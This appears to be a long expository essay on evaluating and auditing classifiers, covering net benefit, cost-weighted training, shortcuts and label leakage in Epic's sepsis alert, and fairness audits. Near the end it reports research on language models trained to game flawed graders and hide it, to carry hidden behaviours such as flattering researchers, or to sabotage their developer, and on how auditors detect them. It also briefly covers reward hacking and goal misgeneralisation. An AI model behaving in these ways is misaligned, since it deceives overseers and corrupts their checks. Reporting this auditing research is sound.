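Decision curve analysis plots a model's net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds, alongside those for acting on everyone and on no one. A model that falls below either line does harm at that threshold. ADNEX stayed above both at thresholds from 5% to 40%. At 10% the margin was narrow, with a net benefit of 0.44 per patient against 0.43 for performing extensive surgery on everyone.

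AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave its AUC at 0.91, but even women at extreme risk would then fall below the threshold. They still recommend reporting AUC, along with a calibration plot, net benefit and the distribution of scores among patients with and without the disease. They advise against accuracy and F1. Accuracy and most similar measures got worse when they rescaled ADNEX's scores, even though the new probabilities were better calibrated.

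The Brier score is the average squared loss, and developers can use it both to train a model and to judge the finished one. Flores and colleagues explain that, if users always choose the right threshold for their costs, the score equals the average cost of mistakes over every threshold from 0 to 1. Critics have objected that this average includes thresholds no doctor would use, so Flores and colleagues average only over a plausible range.

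In a test on breast-cancer risk, the best model depended on the range of thresholds considered. Guidelines for offering the preventive drug tamoxifen use thresholds between 1.66% and 3%. The researchers compared three ordinary models with one trained to perform well near a threshold of 2%. Over all thresholds, the specially trained model had the worst Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. Between 1.66% and 3%, it was the best, with an average loss about 18% lower.

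These distinctions get little attention in practice. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three research conferences in 2024. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers on binary classifiers reported accuracy, and fewer than 15% of papers overall used measures such as the Brier score. Researchers often have no particular decision in mind, which partly excuses the habit, but an organisation choosing a model does.

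### Costs in training or costs afterwards

If an organisation knows that a missed positive costs it nine times as much as a false positive, it can weight positives nine times as heavily in the training loss and apply the default threshold of 0.5. Or it can train an ordinary probability model and apply a threshold of 0.10. A traditional argument in economics for the first option is that the loss should reflect what a bad forecast costs the person who relies on it.

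With perfect learning, the two methods lead to the same decisions. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives the score that minimises a weighted log loss. With a weight of 9, that score is 9p/(9p + 1 − p), which equals 0.5 when p is 0.10. In practice the methods differ because training is imperfect, and changing the loss changes which distinctions the model learns.

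Autor and colleagues argue that weighting the loss by the costs of errors leads to the right choice of classification but can weaken what the model learns. Their pneumonia classifier did better when they applied the costs after training. With a weight of 99 on positive cases, the ideal score is 0.92 for a patient with a 10% risk and 0.99 for one with a 50% risk, so distinguishing the two barely lowers the loss.

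Applying costs afterwards lowered the weighted loss by 7% for pneumonia but only 1.4% for infiltration, another finding on chest X-rays. For two of the four chest conditions, the average quality of the final classifications did not improve.

Gans supports and generalises this work. Suppose an ordinary model separates cases into two equally large groups with risks of 4% and 14%. At a threshold of 10%, the agency acts only on the second group, and the expected cost is 610 per 1,000 cases. If weighted training blurs the groups so that their risks are 8.5% and 9.5%, the agency never acts and the cost rises to 810. Adjusting the threshold afterwards cannot recover the lost distinction. Gans proves that when weighting blurs predictions in this way, the ordinary model is at least as good for every set of costs.

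The theorem does not establish how often weighting has this effect. Gans notes that for common choices of weights the main condition "must be checked rather than taken for granted", and that weighting could even make a model more informative. The breast-cancer test is an apparent counterexample. The ordinary models, used with thresholds of 1.66% to 3%, did worse than the one trained around 2%. This result, though from a single dataset, shows that training for a particular threshold can help.

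Gans also accepts that weighting may be better when people find probabilities hard to use, citing radiologists who overrode accurate AI predictions with worse judgements. This argument holds only if nobody can simplify the model's output after training. An organisation that controls its software could program it to apply the threshold and display a recommendation.

An ordinary probability model is a sensible starting point because developers only need to choose a new threshold if the costs of errors change. If those costs are stable, developers can also train a version with the costs built into its loss, then compare the two versions' total cost on cases kept out of training. Neither method guarantees a limit, such as a maximum number of missed cases, so developers would have to impose it as a constraint during training or check it afterwards.

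### Training on the decision itself

Decision-focused learning goes further than weighting and makes the quality of the final decision the training objective. The usual method, which Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017) call "predict, then optimize", trains a model to predict accurately and then finds the best decision given its predictions. Decision-focused learning instead uses regret as the loss, which is the difference in value between the best decision and the one the predictions led to.

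Suppose a nurse has time for one visit, which would be worth 10 to one patient and 8 to another. If a model predicts 8.9 and 9.1, both predictions are close, but the nurse visits the second patient and the regret, which is the value lost by choosing wrongly, is 2. If a model predicts 20 and 8, its first prediction is far off, but the nurse still visits the right patient and the regret is zero.

Regret has the same flat stretches and jumps as a count of mistakes, so this method also needs a smooth surrogate. Training can also be slow, because the program may have to solve the whole allocation problem repeatedly. Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, describe ordinary training as more stable but say it doesn't take the decision into account. They combine the two methods by letting the prediction loss guide early training and reducing its influence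 later.

The method has had a field trial in India, where the non-profit ARMMAN sends health messages to mothers and its staff can phone only a few of those who may stop listening. *Decisions and Deployment* (2026) compares two ways of training the model that chooses whom to call. The group with the usual service had 1,765 drops in engagement. Calls chosen by the decision-focused model prevented 560 drops, or about 31%, and calls chosen by the model trained first to predict accurately prevented 181, or 10%.

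The benefits of such systems have been inconsistent. *Decision-Focused Evaluation* (2023) reports that ARMMAN's system for choosing which mothers to call reduced drops in engagement by about 30% in an April 2021 study, but had no significant effect in two later studies that used different training data. Engagement is also a proxy, since mothers who keep listening are not necessarily healthier.

These results are consistent with the case against weighted losses, because weighting pushes all the scores in one direction, while regret depends on whether the right people reach the top of the list. The advantage should be greatest when a model is too simple or has too little data to be accurate everywhere, since with perfect predictions ordinary training would lead to the same decisions.

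### Limited places and imperfect compliance

The cost-based threshold assumes that the organisation can act on every case above it, and that acting on one case doesn't affect the others. Many services don't meet these assumptions. For example, when a hospital invites high-risk patients for screening, some ignore the invitation, and those who accept compete for appointments with patients who ask for screening without being invited.

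Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, analyse an example with 100 people. Each person the algorithm flags has a 60% chance of requesting the service, and everyone else has a 10% chance. People's probabilities of needing the service are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the algorithm ranks everyone perfectly, and if there are too many requests, staff choose among them at random. The table gives the expected number of people who need the service and get it.

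| People flagged | Expected requests | 10 places | 20 places | 40 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 20 | 7.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| 30 | 25 | 7.1 | 14.2 | 17.8 |
| 40 | 30 | 7.0 | 14.0 | 21.0 |
| 60 | 40 | 6.5 | 13.0 | 26.0 |

With 40 places, flagging 40 people leaves 10 places empty, so the service should flag 60. With 10 places, unprompted requests would fill every place, but flagging 30 people still raises the result from 5.0 to 7.1 because more of the requests then come from people in need.

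Chan and colleagues prove a general rule for large systems. The service should calculate how many people it must flag to fill its places and how many it should flag to maximize the average need among requesters, then use the larger number. A threshold based only on prediction errors can match this rule by luck, but it will stop matching as capacity changes. Departing from the rule may do little harm, however. With 10 places, flagging 40 people instead of 30 lowers the result by only about 1%.

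The rule also affects the choice of model. Since the service in this example should never flag fewer than about 30 people, it doesn't matter how well a model picks out the top 5. A model's AUC still depends on that ability. Chan and colleagues propose an "operational AUC", which scores a model only at the thresholds the service would use.

They tested both ideas in a simulation based on records from eight New York hospitals, where a physician assistant watches about 200 patients per shift for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. With fixed thresholds, the assistant reached up to 40% fewer sepsis patients in time than with the best threshold. When the assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients, a model with an AUC of 0.806 beat one with an AUC of 0.826 by an average of 13.1% and by as much as 22.8%.

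In the simulation, flagging any patient raised their chance of a check from 10% to 60%. Chan and colleagues based these figures on a consultation with a clinician at the hospitals. In the main version, the assistant chose at random among patients awaiting a check. When the assistant could instead put patients with high scores first, the researchers' threshold remained close to the best one except at very low capacity, where flagging more patients worked better. To apply the rule, a hospital would first need to count how often its staff check patients with and without an alert.

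## Testing which rule the trained model has learned

A sepsis alert is most useful when nobody yet suspects that the patient has sepsis. A classifier can have a high AUC but produce few such alerts if it has learned to recognise patients whom doctors are already treating. Such a rule is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label well in the training data for a reason unrelated to the target construct. A classifier can learn a shortcut even when the label is sound, and the usual accuracy test will not reveal it.

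### Two rules with the same test score

Developers usually set aside a random part of their data, train the model on the rest, and measure its accuracy on the part they set aside. This test catches a model that has merely memorised its training cases, but it can't catch one that has learned a shortcut, because a pattern that runs through all the data appears in both parts.

Of the health programme's 1,000 patients, 100 had an emergency admission. One clinic specialised in very sick people, and 90 of its 100 patients were among them. A rule that flags everyone at that clinic makes 10 false alarms and misses 10 admissions, so its accuracy is 98%. Suppose a rule based on diagnoses and blood tests does equally well. Both rules will score about 98% on any random sample of the records. Then 400 ordinary patients move to the clinic, and 4 of them have an emergency admission. The clinic rule now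 makes 406 false alarms, and its accuracy falls to 59%, while the other rule stays at 98%.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on the ordinary test. They trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random numbers that training starts from. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

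Other shortcuts arise when a misleading pattern improves predictions in the records, so that every well-trained model will learn it. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. In use, the classifier would see the lesion before any surgeon had marked it. The 1990s pneumonia records had a similar fault, because any model that fitted them well had to rate patients with asthma as low-risk.

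In 2018, John Zech and colleagues tested neural networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The networks could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an image came from. Pneumonia was far more common in one system's images than in another's, so recognising the hospital helped to predict the label without any sign of disease.

The remedy depends on why the model learned the shortcut. If the shortcut improves predictions in the records, developers need different data or inputs, and they should expect the ordinary test score to fall. If it is only one of several equally good rules, they may be able to avoid it without lowering that score.

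Research on goal misgeneralisation examines the same ambiguity in systems that remain competent in new conditions but pursue the wrong goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that when a training environment fits two substantially different goals, training may produce an agent that pursues the unintended one in other environments. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes agents trained in a game with twice as many chests as keys. When researchers reversed the proportions, the agents collected every key, although only half were useful. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), researchers trained language models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. The labels were right, but the models learned to choose by position, and their behaviour also changed on kinds of data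 they had never trained on.

### The Epic sepsis alert

Epic Systems, whose medical-records software serves about half of American patients, released a sepsis classifier that hundreds of hospitals adopted. It calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient several times an hour, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Epic developed it on data from 405,000 patient encounters.

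Karandeep Singh, a researcher who evaluated the model, explains the weaknesses of its label in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, although they miss some cases. It also used antibiotic orders as an input.

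In 2021 Singh and his colleagues published a test of the model on 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 hospitalisations at the university's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%), catching 843 of the sepsis cases and missing 1,709. Flagging 18% of hospitalisations at random would have caught about 460, so the alerts did better than chance, but only about one in eight was correct.

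Epic disputed the findings, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do first and had picked a low threshold suited to a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients. It also said the model would probably have found 183 patients with sepsis whom staff might otherwise have missed.

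The choice of threshold partly explains the number of alerts, but not the low AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. A higher threshold would also have missed more cases. Epic's point about the 183 patients is stronger, because they had not received antibiotics in time and had the most to gain. Staff would have had to review about 38 flagged hospitalisations to find each of them.

### How doctors' suspicions get into the data

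A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures, a lactate test, antibiotics or fluids. These orders often enter the record before the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A model that uses them can then raise its score, which counts as an early warning if the evaluation includes every prediction made before the criteria are met. This is label leakage, in which the inputs contain information that exists only because somebody has already recognised the outcome.

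Leakage can make a useless rule look excellent. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 develop sepsis. Doctors order antibiotics early for 80 of those 100 and for 50 of the other 900. A rule that gives a high score to anyone with an antibiotic order has an AUC of 0.87. If the evaluation uses only scores from before the orders, the same rule gives every patient the same score and its AUC is 0.5.

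Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues' *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024) looked for this effect in 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had placed at least one of the four kinds of order before the patient met the criteria. The researchers scored the Epic model three times, with an earlier cut-off each time.

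| Predictions counted | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged cases with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Since about 5% of hospitalisations involved sepsis, an alert in the last row was no better than picking a patient at random. The AUC was 0.61 when the researchers removed only the predictions made after fluid orders, and 0.53 when they removed those made after blood-culture orders. Doctors often order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, so one would expect this pattern if the model was picking up their suspicions.

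Leakage probably explains only part of the fall. Predicting earlier is also harder, because the typical record held 22 orders at the first sign of suspicion and 79 when the patient met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. By this rough comparison, more than half of the fall came from the harder task. The cut-off may also have slightly understated both models' performance, because each patient's result was the highest score before the cut-off, and patients whom doctors treated early had less time to reach a high one. Even so, neither model could pick out patients before their doctors did, which is what hospitals wanted the alert for.

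### Evidence in the alert's favour

A randomised trial of the original model had a better result. In 2019, MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland, assigned nearly 600 emergency patients to either usual care or care in which both doctors and pharmacists received the alert. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* gives figures that match this trial. Patients in the alert group waited a median of 2.3 hours for antibiotics, compared with 3.0 hours under usual care, and spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5.

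This is compatible with the Michigan results. A doctor may suspect sepsis and still be slow to get antibiotics to the patient, and an alert that brings in a pharmacist can shorten that delay without detecting anything new. The trial tested the alert and the pharmacist together, so it can't show how much the predictions contributed. Kamran and colleagues cite another study, which found that patients did not get antibiotics sooner with the model.

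Epic began work on a new sepsis model in 2021 and released it in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that the company adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic also made the model less reliant on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it.

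Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 encounters in four American health systems. Their team included Singh and the doctor who had led the MetroHealth trial. All four systems had tuned the model to their own records. The researchers measured its AUC before patients met the sepsis criteria, and again before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The last two columns of the table use the threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases at each site.

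| Health system | AUC before criteria | AUC before first order | Threshold | Share of flagged cases with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

The earlier cut-off lowered the new model's AUC by only 0.01 to 0.03, so it depends much less on doctors' orders than the original did. The new model also outperformed the original at every site, where the original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Most alerts were still false, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis arising in the next 12 hours.

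Clinicians' behaviour still affects the label. Sepsis-3, as applied in the study, requires a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, so untreated patients, whom an alert could help most, don't count as cases. Doctors also saw the new model's alerts during the study, so an alert that led a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics could help create the label that made it look correct. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, which suggests that this did not happen often.

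Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, avoided the second problem by studying three Boston-area hospitals where the model ran silently, so doctors' reactions to alerts can't be the main reason for its good results. Without local tuning, the model had an AUC of 0.86 across 31,951 hospitalisations. But the study did not limit the evaluation to the time before doctors' first order, so some leakage may still affect the AUC.

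They also found that the AUC depends heavily on what counts as one prediction. The 0.86 figure uses a single score per hospitalisation: the highest in the 8 hours before sepsis, or the highest of the whole stay for patients who never had it. This discards any earlier false alarms for patients who later developed sepsis. When they instead judged each hour's score on whether sepsis followed within 8 hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Muting repeat alerts for 8 hours, as hospitals often do in some form, lowered the AUC to 0.53. In Wong and colleagues' study, the locally tuned model scored 0.75 to 0.85 on individual predictions over 12 hours. The new model seems to be better at identifying who will develop sepsis than when.

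Wong and colleagues report that 95 healthcare organisations used Epic's new sepsis model in August 2025, while more than 100 still used the original. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a meta-analysis in which the sepsis model's average AUC was 0.65. Epic replied that most of the studies were of its first-generation models.

### Testing for shortcuts

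A hospital or developer can begin with the test that exposed the leakage. For each past case, they find when staff first acted on a suspicion and discard every input and prediction after that point. The remaining predictions show whether the score adds to what staff already know. The cutoff won't remove signs of suspicion that never led to an order, such as a worried nurse checking a patient's pulse more often. Applying the same cutoff to a simple comparison model, as Kamran and colleagues did, helps to separate leakage from the difficulty of predicting earlier.

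Developers can also remove a suspect input and retrain. D'Amour and colleagues did this with a model that predicts acute kidney injury. The model performed just as well on the ordinary test without the time stamps in the records, so developers could leave them out. A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the input may have carried real medical information as well as a shortcut. Other inputs can also replace the missing one. If the health programme deletes the clinic code, the patients' postcodes may still identify the clinic.

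Testing at a new site exposes rules that depend on local habits or equipment. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that, across nine hospitals, the original Epic model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* that a different model, Sepsis Watch, had an AUC between 0.906 and 0.960 at four community sites. A poor result at a new hospital doesn't prove that a model learned a shortcut, since sicker patients may be harder to tell apart. A model that did learn a shortcut could still pass at every hospital if it relies on blood culture orders, because doctors everywhere order these tests when they suspect sepsis.

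Another approach is to change an input that shouldn't matter and see whether the prediction changes. Hospitals usually run routine blood tests in the morning, so a test at another hour can mean that a doctor is worried. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of the kidney model, which scored similarly on the ordinary test. They then shifted the times in the patients' records and deleted blood tests that the diagnosis doesn't need. Performance fell, and by different amounts for different versions. When they compared two versions that differed only in their random starting numbers, most of the decisions that changed in one were about different patients or moments from those that changed in the other. This test covers only the inputs that somebody thinks to change. Interpreting the results also takes medical judgement, because kidney function varies somewhat over the day.

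Retraining a model several times shows how much of its behaviour depends on chance. Two models that each misclassify about 50 of 1,000 patients can disagree on as many as 100. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found such disagreements throughout medical AI, with small changes in training leading to different predictions for the same patient. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, and the AUC varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ordinary test. Developers who compare two designs therefore need several versions of each. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that this variation increases the evidence needed to call one design better. Agreement between versions is only weak evidence that they learned the intended rule,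 because every version trained on the old pneumonia records could learn the same rule about asthma.

Developers can inspect the learned rule directly in some models. Researchers noticed the asthma rule because one of the models trained on the pneumonia data was a list of readable rules. A neural network trained on the same data was more accurate, but they could not check it for similar mistakes and decided against using it on patients. For models that can't be read directly, a partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as one input rises. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) used these plots on a prostate cancer model to look for places where predicted risk fell when it should rise according to medical knowledge, or the reverse. Because the plots show averages, they can hide a rule that affects only a few patients, and a shortcut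 that happens to agree with medical expectations will look normal.

A hospital that buys a model usually can't retrain it and may not be able to see the rule it has learned. The hospital can still run the model silently for a few months, store each score with its time, and compare the scores with the time of each doctor's first order.

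## Auditing a classifier that is already in use

Many organisations rely on classifiers they installed years ago, and the staff who use the scores may not know what they predict. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a 2021 guide by Obermeyer and colleagues, describes how to audit these classifiers. The organisation lists its algorithms, writes down what each one ought to predict and what it actually predicts, and measures the difference. It then retrains, restricts or retires the ones that do badly.

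| Step | Data the auditor needs | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| List the algorithms | Purchase records, staff accounts of how they make decisions | Every department |
| State the ideal and actual targets | The programme's aims, the label used in training | Managers, the supplier's documentation |
| Compare scores with the ideal target | Past scores, an independent measure of the target, group membership | Individual records, but not the model's code |
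| Retrain, restrict or retire | Training records with a better label | The supplier's cooperation, or control over how staff use the score |

### Carrying out the audit

The list should include spreadsheets and simple points systems, since these can also determine who gets a place. A score that came with a larger software package is easy to miss. City & State (2026) describes a state comptroller's report that discusses New York City's reliance on its agencies to report their own AI tools. A city spokesman responded that the latest annual list contained a record number of tools. But a list compiled this way will omit any tool that an agency doesn't recognise as AI or forgets to report.

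For each algorithm, the auditor then writes down the ideal target (the target construct) and the actual target (the label). *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) gives an example from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions. The department wanted to find fraudulent benefit claims, but its proxy was whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, which included honest mistakes. An auditor can notice this kind of mismatch before analysing any data.

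The next step is to measure how much the mismatch matters. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) discusses a company that wants good employees and uses "rarely late" as its label. People who live far from work are late more often because of traffic and unreliable trains, even if they do the job better than their colleagues.

Suppose a call centre uses a classifier like this to choose among applicants. To audit it, the company scores 800 employees it hired before it had the classifier. Experienced staff listen to recordings of each employee's calls, without seeing the scores, and judge whether the person is good at the job. Each row of the table represents 200 employees.

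| Score | Home | Rarely late | Good at the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Near | 80% | 55% |
| High | Far | 80% | 70% |
| Low | Near | 50% | 50% |
| Low | Far | 50% | 65% |

The score predicts punctuality equally well for both groups, so testing it against the label would reveal no problem. But it is a poor predictor of the ideal target, since 62.5% of high scorers are good at the job, compared with 57.5% of low scorers, and a gap that small could be due to chance. At either score level, employees who live far away are 15 percentage points more likely to be good at the job than those who live nearby, a gap of about three standard errors. If the company followed the score, it would turn away distant applicants with a 65% chance of being good at the job in favour of nearby ones with a 55% chance.

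The company's earlier managers had approved all of these employees, so the figures may not hold for every applicant. The audit would be harder if the company had hired everyone through the classifier, because there would be few low scorers to compare. Auditors may also lack records of group membership. They can ask people to volunteer this information, or estimate it from names and neighbourhoods, as the tax researchers did.

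With these results, the company could retrain the classifier on the assessments of calls. It would then need to repeat the audit with another measure, because the assessors might have marked people down for their accents. If the supplier refuses to retrain the model, the company could use the score only for jobs where punctuality matters most, or stop using it. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) recommends that public bodies settle such matters in the purchase contract, which would guarantee access to documentation, records of changes and independent testing, and specify whether the buyer can drop the system without losing essential data.

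### A test for discriminant validity

The call centre could measure job performance directly, but many organisations have only rough proxies for their ideal target. Coston's test, which is designed for these organisations, checks whether a score predicts an acceptable outcome better than it predicts an outcome it should not be predicting. The auditor needs only the scores and the recorded outcomes. The test works as follows for a law school's admissions score.

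1. Choose a permissible outcome, such as good grades, and an impermissible one, such as gender.
2. Set aside a random part of the records and use it to turn the score into two probabilities, one for each outcome. Coston uses Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to show how often each outcome occurs at each score.
3. For every other person in the records, calculate the loss on each outcome from the matching probability.
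4. Subtract the loss on the permissible outcome from the loss on the impermissible one. A positive difference means that the score predicted the permissible outcome better for that person.
5. Use a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the differences are positive more often, and by larger amounts, than chance would explain.

Without separate calibration, the comparison would be unfair. A score built to predict good grades is not a probability of being a woman, so its raw loss on gender would be high even if the score contained a lot of information about gender.

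Suppose the calibrated probabilities give one applicant an 80% chance of good grades and a 50% chance of being a woman. She is a woman and gets good grades, so her log losses are 0.22 for grades and 0.69 for gender, a difference of 0.47. Four other applicants have differences of 0.20, −0.15, 0.10 and −0.05. The signed-rank test ignores the signs and ranks the five differences from 1 for the smallest to 5 for the largest. The ranks of the positive differences add up to 5 + 4 + 2 = 11, and those of the negative ones to 3 + 1 = 4. If each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative, the positive total would reach 11 or more 22% of the time. This is above the usual limit of 5%, so the score does not pass.

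When there are several permissible outcomes, the auditor instead ranks each person's losses from lowest to highest and averages the rank of the impermissible outcome across people. The auditor then runs a permutation test, repeatedly shuffling each person's losses among the outcomes. The score passes if the shuffled data rarely produce an average rank as high as the real one.

Failing the test doesn't show that a score predicts the wrong thing. The null hypothesis is that the score predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as a permissible one, and a score passes only if the evidence against this hypothesis is strong. This limits the chance of passing a bad score to 5%, but it doesn't limit the chance of failing a good one. The score in the example may have failed only because five people are too few.

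Coston advises auditors to collect more data when a score fails. If it still fails, they should reconsider the label and whether the task suits prediction. They should not keep adjusting the model until it passes, because repeated attempts make it more likely to pass by chance. For the same reason, auditors who test several models or outcomes need a stricter limit.

### What the test found in two real datasets

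Coston applied the test to American law-school records, using three models that predict whether a student's first-year grades will be above the median. All three used only admission test scores and undergraduate grades. One was an ordinary logistic regression. The other two used adversarial training, in which a second model is trained to predict a personal characteristic from the first model's internal representation, and the first is trained to make that prediction difficult. One was trained to hide race and the other gender. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam.

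The ordinary model and the one trained to hide gender both passed the test for gender, but the ordinary model and the one trained to hide race both failed the test for race. Hiding race had seemed to work when judged by correlations alone, because that model's predictions had a correlation of 0.10 with race and between 0.14 and 0.21 with the permissible outcomes. The model trained to hide race would also have passed the test without separate calibration. Coston concludes that a model's raw predictions can look unrelated to race while still containing information that calibration recovers.

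However, the test has a weakness here because 93% of the people in the data were white. Predicting a 93% chance of being white for everyone uses no information about any individual, yet its average log loss is only 0.25, compared with 0.69 for predicting a 50% chance of above-median grades for everyone. A score with no information about race would therefore be very likely to fail the test.

Coston's results for family income show the same effect. About 8% of applicants were in the top income category, and the ordinary model could barely identify them, with an AUC of 0.54 compared with 0.65 for final grades, yet it still failed the test for income. The failure for race is therefore weak evidence about whether adversarial training worked. AUC does not rise merely because one outcome is very common, so it provides better evidence against the ordinary model, whose AUC was 0.89 for race but only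 0.63 for first-year grades and 0.76 for the bar exam. Auditors could adapt the test by measuring how much the score improves on a constant prediction for each outcome.

The second dataset covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, who had scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. The permissible outcome was re-arrest within two years, and the impermissible ones were being under 25 and being Black. The score clearly failed for age. It narrowly failed for race, where the p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if the starting assumption were true) was 0.0255. That would have passed a single test at the 5% limit, but running two tests lowered the limit to 0.025.

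Passing the test for race would not have made COMPAS valid, because the test doesn't check whether re-arrest is a good proxy for offending. The data also leave out defendants who stayed in jail, which is known as the selective labels problem. To interpret the age result, it helps to know that the score was about as good at picking out defendants under 25 (AUC 0.69) as at picking out those whom the police later re-arrested (AUC 0.70).

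### Searching for a hidden objective

Coston's test requires the auditor to name a suspect outcome in advance. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether auditors could find an objective without one. They trained a language model to give answers that would score well with the automated graders used in training, even where those graders were known to be wrong. They then trained it not to reveal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

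Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the objective. All three could examine the model's internal workings and search its training data. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies.

Later work used AI agents as auditors, because people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Tools for examining the model's internal workings and searching its training data were again essential. The researchers had used this exercise while developing the agent, so the figures may be too high.

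Sheshadri and colleagues then built 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most useful addition, a tool in which another model wrote many varied passages for the target model to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools for examining the target model's internal workings helped less, and made the agent do worse on some models.

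The difference from the earlier results may be due to the tools, since none of those in *AuditBench* searched the training data. Auditing was also easier when models had learned a hidden behaviour from documents describing it than when they had learned it from example conversations. For the most difficult group of models, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points.

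Auditors do better when a model does not try to hide its behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing.

An ordinary classifier isn't built to hide its target, and its developers have usually recorded the label in the training code or documentation. An auditor with those records can find the actual target in minutes. Without them, the auditor has to infer it from the classifier's scores, much as the fourth team had to infer an objective from replies. Even with full records, the auditor still has to check for shortcuts, because nobody will have written those down.

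### New York City's hiring law

Laws that require audits often don't cover the target. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use for hiring and promotion. An independent auditor must examine each tool every year, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

The audit compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the women's impact ratio is 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8. For tools that produce a score, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum and requires no action if the ratio is low.

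The calculation does not include how well anyone later does the job. An employer that chose applicants by lottery would probably have ratios close to 1 if each group was large enough. The call centre's audit would not show that punctuality was the wrong label, and it would not compare people who live nearby with people who live far away.

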